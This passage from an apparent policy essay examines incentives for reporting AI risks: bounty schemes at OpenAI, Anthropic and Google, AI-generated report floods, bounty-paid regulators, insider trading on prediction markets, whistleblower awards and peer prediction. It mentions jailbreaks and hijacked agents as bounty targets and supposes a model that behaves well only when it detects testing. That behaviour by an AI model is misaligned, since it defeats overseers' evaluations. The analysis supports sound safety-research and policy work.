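Higher rewards are also expensive, because the company pays more for bugs it would have received anyway. Google's monthly bill, estimated by multiplying the number of bugs by the average payment, rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. If the new rewards caused the whole increase in bugs, each extra bug cost about $11,500, nearly three times the new average payment. Each extra high-merit bug cost about $16,800, which is probably cheap for a company of Google's size.

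### Why earlier research found that pay hardly mattered

Before the Google study, the best evidence suggested that hunters barely respond to money. Sridhar and Ng analysed more than 3,800 monthly records from HackerOne programmes between 2014 and 2020 and estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median, which means that doubling the reward would bring in only about 10 to 20% more valid reports. They concluded that hunters work largely for reasons other than money, and that companies with little money can still benefit from a bounty.

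The two studies agree more than they seem to. Google's overall elasticity of 0.21 is almost the same as Sridhar and Ng's estimate, and the strong response appears only among the most valuable bugs. Sridhar and Ng had no data on severity, so they could not have detected that response.

Hunters can care about money even when the elasticity is low. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, hunters rated pay and the chance to learn as the most important benefits of the work, and reputation as one of the least. Someone who has already found a flaw and needs $536 to write it up will stay silent for $100 but report it for $800. Doubling the reward to $1,600 brings no further report from her.

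A company that wants to hear about flaws people have already noticed can therefore offer a small reward, provided that reporting is easy. If it wants somebody to spend weeks looking for a flaw nobody has noticed, raising a small reward slightly will achieve very little, because the reward has no effect until it exceeds the cost of the search.

### What AI companies pay for

AI companies now run bounties for safety flaws as well as ordinary security flaws. OpenAI opened a public scheme in March 2026, mainly for cases in which an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, does something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares OpenAI's scheme with those at Anthropic and Google. The essay was written when GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's current model, and the private schemes change often.

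| Scheme | Payment | What earns it | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public | From $250 | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Anyone |
| OpenAI, biology | $25,000 | One method that gets a named model past its safeguards on all five test questions | Approved applicants who agree to secrecy |
| Anthropic, biology | Up to $35,000 | A new method that works across a fixed set of harmful questions | Approved or invited people who agree to secrecy |
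| Google | Up to $20,000 | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of private data, theft of a model | Anyone |

Anthropic's top payment has risen from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and then $35,000. All of these are far below the $1 million that Rethink Priorities once suggested, and below what the tester needs for a two-week search. Even if she were certain to be first and to have her report accepted, a 20% chance of $35,000 would be worth only $7,000 to her. With her original chances, $35,000 would pay for about 39 hours of work, and OpenAI's $250 minimum would pay for 17 minutes. The schemes are attractive to people who already have a promising method or can find one much faster than she can.

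Restricting entry helps the people who get in, since they have fewer rivals. It also excludes anyone who has found a flaw but can't show relevant experience.

At the time of the essay, OpenAI's public scheme had paid rewards for six flaws, and its average payment over the previous three months was the $250 minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the essay, is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it is also possible that too few people knew about the scheme or that OpenAI was reluctant to pay. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why.

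A bounty that has drawn no reports is as hard to interpret as a price that hasn't moved. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that any hunter who looks has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance of a flaw falls to about 10% if ten hunters have searched independently and found nothing, but only to 44% if one has. A company could make its bounty much more informative by publishing how many people searched and for how long.

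### Flaws that fall outside the terms

OpenAI's public scheme pays for a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Some threshold is understandable, because a reviewer who tries an attack that works 10% of the time has a 73% chance of seeing it fail three times in a row, and may reasonably conclude that the report is mistaken. But an attacker who makes 22 independent attempts with the same attack has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, and if the attack reaches a thousand users, it will hijack about a hundred agents.

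The essay calls the 50% rule far too strict. It also quotes more flexible wording from the scheme's page, which allows "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the hunter can show that the result was not due to chance. A hunter with a 10% attack would have to guess which wording the reviewers will apply. If she thinks this uncertainty halves her chance of acceptance, the reward she needs doubles.

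The public schemes at OpenAI and Google also exclude most jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give answers its developer has forbidden. This keeps out thousands of reports that a chatbot was rude or repeated something anyone could look up. It also keeps out reports of dangerous answers, unless a private scheme on that subject is open. OpenAI's biology scheme lasted about three months and covered one model in one product, and Anthropic's in May 2025 was open for about a week. A method that works on only four of the five questions in OpenAI's biology scheme doesn't meet the posted condition, though it may be almost as dangerous as one that works on all five.

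OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the report includes "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Many of the problems that worry AI safety researchers have no such remedy. If a model behaves well only when it detects that someone is testing it, a bounty hunter might be able to demonstrate the behaviour without knowing how to remove it.

Errors in a company's safety claims are even harder to fit into these terms. Suppose a company announces that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and the tester measures 93%. The model therefore fails seven times as often as the company claims, but each individual failure is an ordinary jailbreak. Her 15% estimate of the chance of a serious incident doesn't fit any category. She would also earn nothing for finding that a safeguard works better than people fear, so bounties can correct published claims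 in only one direction.

### The cost of reading reports

The company also pays to check the reports it rejects. Suppose each report takes an engineer an hour to check, at $100 an hour. The company then spends about $670 on checking for each real flaw if 15% of reports are genuine, and $10,000 if 1% are. HackerOne's public programmes had 3.5 times as many hunters as its private ones but received about ten times as many invalid reports, according to Sridhar and Ng, who wrote before language models could produce a convincing report in seconds.

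*Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) estimates that AI has multiplied both good and bad submissions by ten. In August 2026, Apple limited the number of open reports after unchecked AI findings filled its queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes a valuable flaw that got lost among the AI reports. GitHub responded to AI-generated reports by splitting its bounty into a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

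*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists other measures. Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, allows newcomers one report a day until they earn their first payment. The Node.js software project stopped accepting reports from people with no track record on HackerOne. Such rules are hard on someone like the tester, who may have one important thing to report in her life.

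Cantina, another platform, asks for a deposit with each report, keeps it if the report is spam, and returns it if an honest report turns out to be wrong. With a $1,000 reward and a $50 deposit, a spammer whose reports have a 1% chance of success would on average win $10 and lose almost $50 per report. An honest hunter with an 80% chance of success risks very little, as long as she trusts the reviewers to tell an honest mistake from spam.

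Oyama and colleagues analyse how such rules affect the company that receives the reports. In their model, hunters and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. Hunters join until their expected gain just covers the burden of the rules. Attackers don't submit reports, so the rules don't affect them. In the main example, increasing the burden by about a third cuts the number of expert hunters from 26 to 9. The company has fewer reports to read, but attackers find more flaws first.

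If reading reports is free, the stricter rules raise the company's total costs by 9%. At the highest reading cost in the example, they lower those costs by 16%. If reading is free and a breach costs a little over three times as much, the rules do more than nine times as much harm, because they drive out every hunter. When some hunters stay, the damage can be hard to notice, since they face fewer rivals and each succeeds more often.

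Oyama and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, and their model contains no spam, so it omits the main benefit of the rules. It also assumes that hunters and attackers look for the same flaws. In data from the research organisation RAND, someone else independently found under 1% of flaws within 90 days, though about 40% over 14 years. Still, the model shows that a company should count the good reports it loses as well as the bad ones it avoids. A filter that rejects only bad reports would prevent that loss, and platforms are trying to build one with AI. HackenProof already sorts 70% of its submissions without a human, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). With any filter, hunters have less reason to send another report after a valid one is rejected.

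### When finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how quickly the difficulty can move from finding flaws to fixing them. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, tried asking people to declare their use of AI, then banning them, then shaming them in public. LWN reports that none of this was enough, and curl ended its bounty in January 2026.

The reports kept coming, and their quality improved. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a later post by Stenberg, says the volume doubled again, about 15 to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, and nearly all showed signs of AI assistance. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. In a post quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg called the quality "way higher than ever before", but he was working longer hours than he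 ever had and could not keep up.

This fits the hunter's condition. If an AI agent cuts the cost of a search from $8,000 to $50, the tester needs a reward of only about $450, and curiosity or a small gain in reputation might be enough without a payment. But her rivals have similar agents, so she is also less likely to report a flaw first. The longer curl takes to fix each flaw, the more duplicate reports it will receive.

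A larger reward would not have helped curl, which needed people to repair the flaws. AI companies have more staff, but some of their flaws may be harder to repair. OpenAI says it excludes forbidden answers from its public scheme because they are complex and traditional security fixes don't work on them. A company can pay to learn exactly how a safeguard fails and still release the next model with the same weakness.

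### Paying inspectors only for what they catch

Some proposals would have governments license private regulators and require every AI company to hire one. A government could pay these regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, which would save it from paying for inspections that find nothing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that this would fail because companies would change their behavior in response.

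In the model, a regulator decides whether to be careful or careless. Careful inspection costs 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while careless inspection is free and catches nobody. Companies see which kind of regulator they have and then decide whether to develop AI safely. Skipping safety work is faster, so many will skip it if nobody is likely to catch them.

If a careful regulator deters its companies from unsafe behavior, it has no violations left to catch. It has paid for good inspection but earns no bounty, so it becomes careless, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied whichever of their peers did best. When the regulators were paid by bounty, they learned not to invest in good inspection, and the companies behaved as if there were no regulators.

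The paper instead recommends "vigilant" pay, in which the government pays every regulator and takes the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour. The table gives a regulator's profit when the payment is 1.2 units, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
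| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Vigilant pay makes careful inspection worthwhile in the middle row, where it helps most. The bottom row shows why the simulated market still had lapses. Once companies behave safely out of habit, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one until some company notices and takes advantage.

The bounty in this example is too small to pay for careful inspection even if every company is unsafe, since a 60% chance of 1.2 units is worth only 0.72. If a sponsor raised the bounty to 3 units, a careful regulator would make 0.8 while companies were reckless but lose 1 once they reformed. Bova and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't depend on the size of the bounty.

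This result depends on companies knowing how carefully their regulator looks. If companies had to guess, a regulator paid 3 units per catch would find careful inspection worthwhile whenever more than 56% of them were unsafe. A bounty of 10 units would lower that threshold to 17%. Large bounties and surprise inspections could therefore reduce recklessness but not eliminate it, because regulators would stop looking if there were nothing to find.

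Vigilant pay is also demanding, because the government must find out what the regulators missed. In the model it always does. With a payment of 1.2 units, it would have to discover at least 83% of missed failures for careful inspection to pay better than careless inspection, while with a payment of 5 units, 20% would be enough. But Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments also encourage regulators to hold back companies whose risks are worth taking. They acknowledge that private regulators may not want a business in which one missed failure costs them their income, and that regulators and companies might collude. They add that bounties give regulators a reason to exaggerate bad news, since regulators would earn money only from it.

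Public bounty hunters avoid part of this problem. A company can't easily tell how many strangers are examining its model, and most of the flaws they find are unintentional. But hunters leave when flaws become rare, as they did on HackerOne, so a safer model could mean that fewer people examine its successor. A company could keep some of them by paying them to search, as well as for the flaws they find. Google has offered grants to a small group of its best hunters alongside its bounties.

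A company that pays a grant may not know whether the hunter did the work. It could withhold the grant if somebody else later found a flaw she had missed, which would be vigilant pay for an individual. But this threat would be weak for the tester, because even two weeks of honest searching would give her only a 20% chance of finding a flaw. If others were certain to expose any flaw she missed, working would save her grant only 20% of the time, so the grant would have to be at least $40,000 to make $8,000 of work worthwhile.

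## Why people inside AI companies may not correct the price

The tester works for herself, so she risks only her time and her stake by trading. An engineer who runs similar tests inside an AI company, months before outsiders see the model, can also lose her job and her shares if she trades, and she may face prosecution. The engineer probably knows more than the tester, but she would make the same small profit.

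Suppose an engineer is certain from internal results that a serious incident will happen, while an LMSR market with b at $1,000 puts the chance at 10%. The most she can win is b × ln(10), or about $2,300, and to win nearly all of that she has to spend $4,500 pushing the price to 99%. If her employer catches her, she expects to lose $500,000 in pay, shares and legal costs. The trade is worth making only if her chance of getting caught is below about 0.5%. For an engineer who is less sure of the incident, the chance of getting caught would have to be even lower.

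| Her estimate | Expected profit | Highest risk of detection worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $12 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 30% | $154 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 50% | $511 | 1 in 980 |
| 100% | $2,303 | 1 in 217 |

If the risk of detection is 5%, her expected loss is $25,000. A sponsor could raise b to about $10,900 to cover that loss for an engineer who is certain. For an engineer who puts the probability at 15%, b would have to be about $2 million, and she would have to bet $117,000 to move the price to her estimate. A bet that large would also be much easier to notice.

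### Bets on OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over activity on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, its CEO of applications, told staff that the person had used confidential information in connection with sites such as Polymarket, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders don't know whether they concerned a product launch, a safety problem or something else.

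Other suspicious bets are better documented because Polymarket's ledger is public, though its traders use pseudonyms. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023, based on the account's age and trading history and the size of the bet. These bets were on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, a new account bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on the right outcome.

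The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* has a similar report about GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on December 11, 2025. Four accounts that had bet on a release by December 13 together made more than $13,000.

These patterns are suspicious but don't prove insider trading. New accounts also place losing bets, and without a count of those bets, it is hard to tell how many of the 77 positions came from insiders.

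None of the publicly described trades was on a safety test or a flaw in a model. The trades on Altman's removal had some bearing on oversight, since that was a dispute about who controlled the company, but the rest were on product launches. This doesn't show that employees who know about dangers refuse to trade on them, because there are far more markets on launch dates than on safety failures, and a search for large bets would miss an engineer who spent $50 in a thin market. The fired employee's trades might also have been an exception. The clearest known case of insiders trading on news about AI risk still involves the 2023 extinction statement, which was about to be published anyway.

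The largest known case at a technology company also has nothing to do with safety. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Prosecutors say he looked up confidential data and bet on who would top Google's list of the year's most-searched people.

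Some of those prices were badly wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that he bet $937,688 against Bianca Censori, the wife of the musician Kanye West, at an average implied probability of about 85%. That was presumably the price of the "no" contracts he bought, because at 15 cents he would have won over $5 million on this bet alone, several times his alleged total profit. The market therefore priced Censori about 15 points too high. He also bet on the eventual winner, the singer d4vd, when the price was near zero.

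Someone who stands to gain $1.2 million, and who would lose those winnings and another $500,000 if caught, would still profit on average from trading unless the chance of being caught is above about 70%. The threat of prison makes the real loss larger. A penalty that stops an engineer from making $2,300 in a market on AI safety may therefore fail to stop someone who can make $1.2 million in a market on celebrity searches.

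### What the law and the exchanges forbid

US law allows some trading on private information. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026) explains that the main rule, Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), prohibits fraud. The CFTC has used it against people who traded on misappropriated information, meaning they broke a duty to whoever gave it to them. An engineer who trades on her employer's confidential test results probably breaks such a duty. Tipping off a friend isn't safe either, because courts can hold them both liable if the friend trades. The independent tester, who examined a public model on her own account, has no duty of secrecy and can generally trade on what she found.

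Kalshi's own rules go further and bar trading by anyone with access to important nonpublic information about the subject of a contract, whether or not the trade would break a duty. They also bar trading by anyone with any influence over the outcome. Read literally, the first rule might exclude even the independent tester until she publishes her results. Rules that Polymarket published in March 2026 prohibit trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by people who can shape the outcome (Roberts 2026, *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*). The last of these could cover an engineer who helps decide whether a model is ready for release, even if she learned nothing secret.

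It is less clear how the criminal law applies. Rule 180.1 covers "swaps", a class of financial contract. By April 2026, two federal district courts had found that sports bets were swaps and two had found that they weren't. Spagnuolo's lawyers have asked a court to dismiss his case on similar grounds. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), they argue that treating such bets as swaps would make a charity raffle a financial instrument, and that the US has no authority over an Italian in Switzerland who bets on a foreign platform. They also say that the search data had no commercial value to Google.

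The last argument relies on an appeals court's ruling that confidential business information counts as property under the wire fraud law only if it has commercial value to the company. This argument would probably help an AI safety engineer less than it might help Spagnuolo. A company whose model has failed a safety test can lose customers if the result becomes public, so it has a commercial interest in secrecy.

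In October 2026, a Manhattan judge was still considering whether a former special forces soldier had committed insider trading by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). The soldier had helped plan the operation that captured Maduro.

This uncertainty is little comfort to the engineer. The charges against Spagnuolo carry maximum sentences of 10, 20 and 20 years, and even a successful defence is expensive. Her employer can also fire her before the courts decide what counts as a swap. Few of the more than 100 companies that Semafor asked had explicit rules on prediction markets (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). OpenAI was an exception, having recently updated its policy to ban bets based on confidential information.

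Exchanges may also become more likely to detect insiders who trade. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders* describes a CFTC proposal to make regulated exchanges collect each trader's employer and occupation. An exchange could then see at once that somebody betting on an AI company works there.

Most of the prediction market bills before Congress target officials or particular kinds of event, according to Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress*. One Senate bill would prohibit anyone from using important nonpublic information to trade in prediction markets. The proposed BETS OFF Act would remove some contracts from regulated exchanges, including those on outcomes that one person fully controls or already knows. It exempts events that are mainly financial or commercial, so whether exchanges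 could list a contract on a company pausing its AI training might depend on whether regulators saw a pause as a business decision.

### Should markets welcome insiders?

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has defended informed trading by saying it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). The argument is strongest where only insiders know the answer. If an AI company has found a danger and told nobody, outside research on public models won't reveal it. An employee's trade could warn the public without disclosing a dangerous technical detail, though people wouldn't know why the price had risen.

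Prosecutors reply that employees who trade this way betray their employers and damage the integrity of the market. People who lose to insiders may also stop trading. Suppose a trader who offers contracts thinks the chance of an incident is 10%, but one in ten of her buyers works at the company and knows that it will happen. On average, the contracts she sells are then worth

10% × $1 + 90% × $0.10 = $0.19

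She has to charge at least 19 cents to break even. The tester, who thinks the probability is 15%, would no longer buy, so the market would lose her smaller correction. Letting insiders trade can therefore bring an occasional large correction but prevent many smaller ones. Outsiders also have less reason to spend weeks on research if an employee can look up the answer in an afternoon.

An LMSR market funded by a sponsor largely avoids this problem. The program that sets prices does not charge more to offset losses to insiders, and the engineer's profit comes from the sponsor, which also weakens the complaint that insiders cheat other traders. The employer can still insist on secrecy. An AI company may have good reasons to do so, since a sudden price rise could alert attackers to a weakness before the company has fixed it.

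Insiders can also affect the outcomes they bet on. An employee who holds "yes" contracts on an incident gains if she leaves a flaw in place, and one who holds "no" contracts gains if she prevents the incident or hides it until the market resolves. Few people would cause a disaster in a market that pays at most $2,300, but much less money would persuade someone to wait a few days before telling her colleagues about a flaw so that she can buy contracts first.

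The case for letting insiders trade on safety questions seems strongest when a sponsor pays, the employer agrees in advance and the employee has already reported the problem internally. Few employers would agree if the price were public. Without their agreement, insiders may not trade even if the exchange allows it, because the exchange's permission doesn't protect them from being fired.

### When the person who knows is free to trade

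Manifold lets users open markets about their own plans, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. These users know more than everyone else about the outcome and are allowed to trade on that knowledge. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 6,150 of these markets, opened by 1,660 people, with 6,272 markets about outside events, such as elections and technology releases, opened by people who had never opened one about themselves.

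| | Markets about the creator | Markets about other events |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved yes | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Average final price | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Brier score of the final price | 0.105 | 0.049 |
| Average movement toward the outcome | 27.8 points | 37.3 points |
| Share of that movement due to the creator's trades | 38% | 9% |

Final prices overstated the chance of success by 4.4 percentage points in markets about their own creator and by 0.9 points in other markets. For markets about the creator priced between 20% and 80%, the overstatement was 9.4 points. Adjusting for differences in size, length and typical price reduces the gap between the two kinds of market from 3.5 points to 2.2. The gap is about as large when comparing only markets by the same people.

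The error could arise without the creators' own optimism. Almost all the markets opened at 50%, and the overstatement appeared within a day of trading, even where the creator never traded. On the first day, other traders pushed prices on outside events down by an average of 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events usually happen. They pushed prices on people's goals down by only 0.8 points, although most of those goals failed too. These traders may have been rooting for the creator, or they may have known only the stated goal, but Chen and colleagues could not tell which.

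Nearly half of the creators' contribution to correcting the price came in the last day before the market closed, but the overstatement was largest a week before closing. Creators bought the winning side more often than strangers did, but mostly at prices that already reflected much of what they knew, so they earned no more per contract. About 40% of creators never traded before the final price, although they would not have been fired for trading.

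A statistical adjustment for the crowd's optimism improved the Brier score of later markets by only about 1.5%, which might be due to chance. The crowd mainly had trouble telling which goals would succeed, and lowering every price doesn't fix that. A sponsor who wanted more accurate prices on AI companies' plans would likewise gain little by subtracting a few points from each price.

The comparison with AI companies works best for questions about a company's announced goals, such as whether it will finish promised safety tests on time. Outsiders can read the promise without seeing the progress, much as Manifold's traders could read a stranger's plan to finish a thesis. If the same bias applied, the price would be too high, and the people running the tests would be the ones who could correct it.

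It works less well for the market on a serious incident. In the 294 Manifold markets that named something the creator wouldn't want, such as an illness or a relapse, the average overstatement was only half a point, and the true figure could easily be zero. There is no reason to expect crowds to overstate the chance of an AI disaster as they overstate a stranger's chance of going to the gym.

The 38% figure is even harder to apply to AI companies. The Manifold market creators usually control the outcome and declare the result, so some may have bought the winning side because they were about to make it win. One safety engineer among hundreds rarely has that power. But many people at a company know part of the answer, and several could correct the price if they were free to trade. The study therefore shows that informed people can make a large part of a price correction when trading is permitted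 and costs them almost nothing, but it can't measure how much information a market loses when employees stay out.

### Markets inside the company

An employer can remove most of the engineer's risk by running the market itself. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) reports that internal markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials company beat expert forecasts by as much as 25%. The figure comes from Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), where it refers to average squared error, so a 25% reduction makes the typical error about 13% smaller, which is still useful.

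Google achieved this with small prizes, spending about $10,000 a quarter, or roughly $25 to $100 for each active trader. Its traders, like those in the replication markets, already knew the subject from their work, and Google also gave them permission to trade. Suppose the engineer needs only 15 minutes to take part, worth $25. With b at $1,000 and a price of 10%, she would trade if her estimate were above about 17%. An outsider with a $200 cost would need an estimate above about 33%. The company could lose at most about $2,300 on a market that opened at 10%, so a hundred such markets would put about $230,000 at risk.

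Cowgill and Zitzewitz also found that Google's markets were too optimistic about outcomes that were good for the company, and that new employees were among the most optimistic traders. The bias shrank over time as more experienced and successful traders bet against it. An internal market on safety might have the same bias at first, with prices that put the chance of an incident too low.

The bigger difficulty is that betting that the company's next model will cause an incident might threaten an employee's career, whereas forecasting quarterly sales rarely does. If the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that her manager will identify her and that she will lose a promotion worth $50,000, her expected loss is $500. That is enough to keep her out of the market unless her estimate is close to 50%. Doubling the prizes would help less than hiding her identity. An outside auditor could run the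 market and show managers only the prices, although a small team might still guess who had traded.

The company would also decide who else saw the price. Managers might delay a release because of an accurate internal price, but that wouldn't help a regulator who saw only a public price of 10%. A regulator could ask for the internal prices, but some employees would then have a reason to bet the price down if they expected publication to hurt the value of their shares. With b at $1,000, a trader who pushes a price from 15% down to 10% loses only about $12 on average if the right figure is 15%.

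### Awards and protection for whistleblowers

An engineer who reports a danger to a regulator doesn't need a trading partner, and the law may protect her. In finance, she may also receive an award. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission give whistleblowers between 10 and 30% of the money the agencies collect in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. If a company pays a $10 million penalty, the award is $1 million to $3 million. An engineer who expected to lose $500,000 by reporting would need a 50% chance of the smaller award to break even, or a 17% chance of the larger one.

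Few tips to the SEC lead to an award. In its 2024 financial year, the agency paid $255 million to 47 people and received about 25,000 tips, though two individuals sent more than half of them. A documented report from a senior employee must have a much better chance than the average tip, but she would probably wait years to learn whether she would be paid.

Some evidence suggests that large awards bring in reports. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied corporate frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such awards. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the awards may not explain the whole difference.

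*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that larger financial incentives led to more lawsuits under the law on fraud against the government, and that a higher share of them ended in settlements. If bigger awards had mainly attracted worthless claims, that share should have fallen.

The harm to employees who speak up is also well documented. Among the employees Dyck and colleagues could identify by name, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

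The financial awards cover only a small part of what the engineer knows. An AI company that lied to investors about its safety tests might have broken securities law, and reporting that could qualify for an award. But a company doesn't break the law just because its staff think the chance of an incident is 15% and the public thinks it is 10%. An award, like a bounty, requires a report that meets fixed criteria, while a market would pay the engineer something for trading on the five-point difference.

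Laws written for AI have concentrated on protecting employees who report dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. It also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The ban on retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it leaves out an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else.

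The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, is broader. It would cover contractors as well as employees, give people who suffered retaliation their jobs back with double back pay, and stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights. The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. None of these three measures gives the whistleblower a share of the penalties.

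Some people will speak without payment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. (OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares.) Under a threshold based on money alone, he would have stayed silent. But a regulator can't assume that the one person who knows about a flaw will be as willing to give up money to speak.

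Protection and awards can partly replace each other. If the engineer has a 20% chance of an award and expects to lose $500,000, the award has to be at least $2.5 million to cover her loss. If the law lets her recover four-fifths of that loss, an award of $500,000 is enough. Either way, the public price stays wrong until the regulator publishes what she reported, after which the tester can trade on the news without risking anyone's job.

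## Paying for judgements that no event will settle

Suppose an AI company publishes a safety argument, a document that explains why its new model won't help anyone build a biological weapon. A tester could read it in two hours and judge whether the reasoning holds, but no event will ever show whether she is right. If no attack follows, the argument may have been sound, or perhaps nobody tried. Prediction markets and proper scoring rules need an outcome to determine payment, so a sponsor who wants her judgement has to pay her on some other basis. Researchers have proposed using other people's reports, submitted evidence or a judge's final opinion.

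### Paying people whose reports match

In the simplest scheme, the sponsor asks two reviewers for separate verdicts and pays both if they agree. Suppose careful reviewers find 90% of such arguments sound, always agree with each other, and spend $200 worth of time reading each argument. The sponsor offers each reviewer $1,000 for matching verdicts. If both read the argument, each makes $800. If one skips the reading and says "sound", she still matches a careful colleague 90% of the time and makes $900 on average. If both skip it and say "sound", each makes $1,000.

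Peer prediction tries to fix this by making a person's pay depend on how her report relates to other people's reports, with more for agreement on a surprising answer. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, build on a version called the 1/prior rule. If μ is the share of reviewers expected to say "sound", each reviewer gets

k × (1 − μ) if both say "sound",

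k × μ if both say "flawed", and

nothing if they disagree.

The sponsor chooses k. If μ is 90% and k is $1,000, agreeing on "sound" pays $100 and agreeing on "flawed" pays $900. The table shows the tester's average profit after subtracting the cost of any reading she does.

| What the reviewers do | Simple agreement, $1,000 | 1/prior, k = $1,000 | 1/prior, k = $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read | $800 | −$20 | $340 |
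| She says "sound" unread, the other reads | $900 | $90 | $270 |
| Both say "sound" unread | $1,000 | $100 | $300 |
| Both say "flawed" unread | $1,000 | $900 | $2,700 |

With k at $1,000, two reviewers who both give the obvious answer without reading the argument make $100 each, while two who read it lose $20 each. Tripling the reward makes reading worthwhile for a reviewer who expects her colleague to read. Even then, both would earn far more if they could coordinate on always saying "flawed". The usual remedy is to ask about many similar arguments and pay less to reviewers who give the same answer every time.

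The sponsor has to pay most where the answer seems most obvious. Under the 1/prior rule, reading the argument adds k × μ × (1 − μ) to a reviewer's average pay, where μ is the share of arguments that reviewers expect to be sound. If they expect 99% to be sound, k has to exceed about $20,200 to cover a reading cost of $200.

Freeman and colleagues designed their scheme for prediction markets in which arbiters settle vague questions and may also hold contracts. Each contract pays $1 multiplied by the fraction of arbiters who report "yes", so with ten arbiters, one vote changes its value by 10 cents. Traders pay fees that compensate the arbiters for looking up the answer.

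In the paper's example, a market on whether the Democratic candidate leads in the polls closes at 89%. One arbiter finds that the Democrat is ahead. But a tenth of her colleagues read only conservative sources that always favour the Republican, so she estimates the chance that a colleague agrees with her at 90% at most. With k at $100, an honest report then earns her only $1 more on average than a lie. If she owns more than ten "no" contracts, she makes more money by lying.

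Their remedy replaces μ with the midpoint between what an arbiter expects of her colleagues after seeing a "yes" and what she expects after seeing a "no". If those figures are 90% and 10%, honesty earns her $40 more than lying, and she would need over 400 contracts before lying became more profitable. They also assume a limit on how much an arbiter can spend in the market, and suggest assigning arbiters only after trading ends.

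This protects the honesty of people who have already looked, but it can weaken the incentive to look. In the safety-argument example the midpoint is 50%, so the rule becomes simple agreement again. With k at $1,000, the gain from reading falls from $90 to $50.

### Letting the last forecast replace the event

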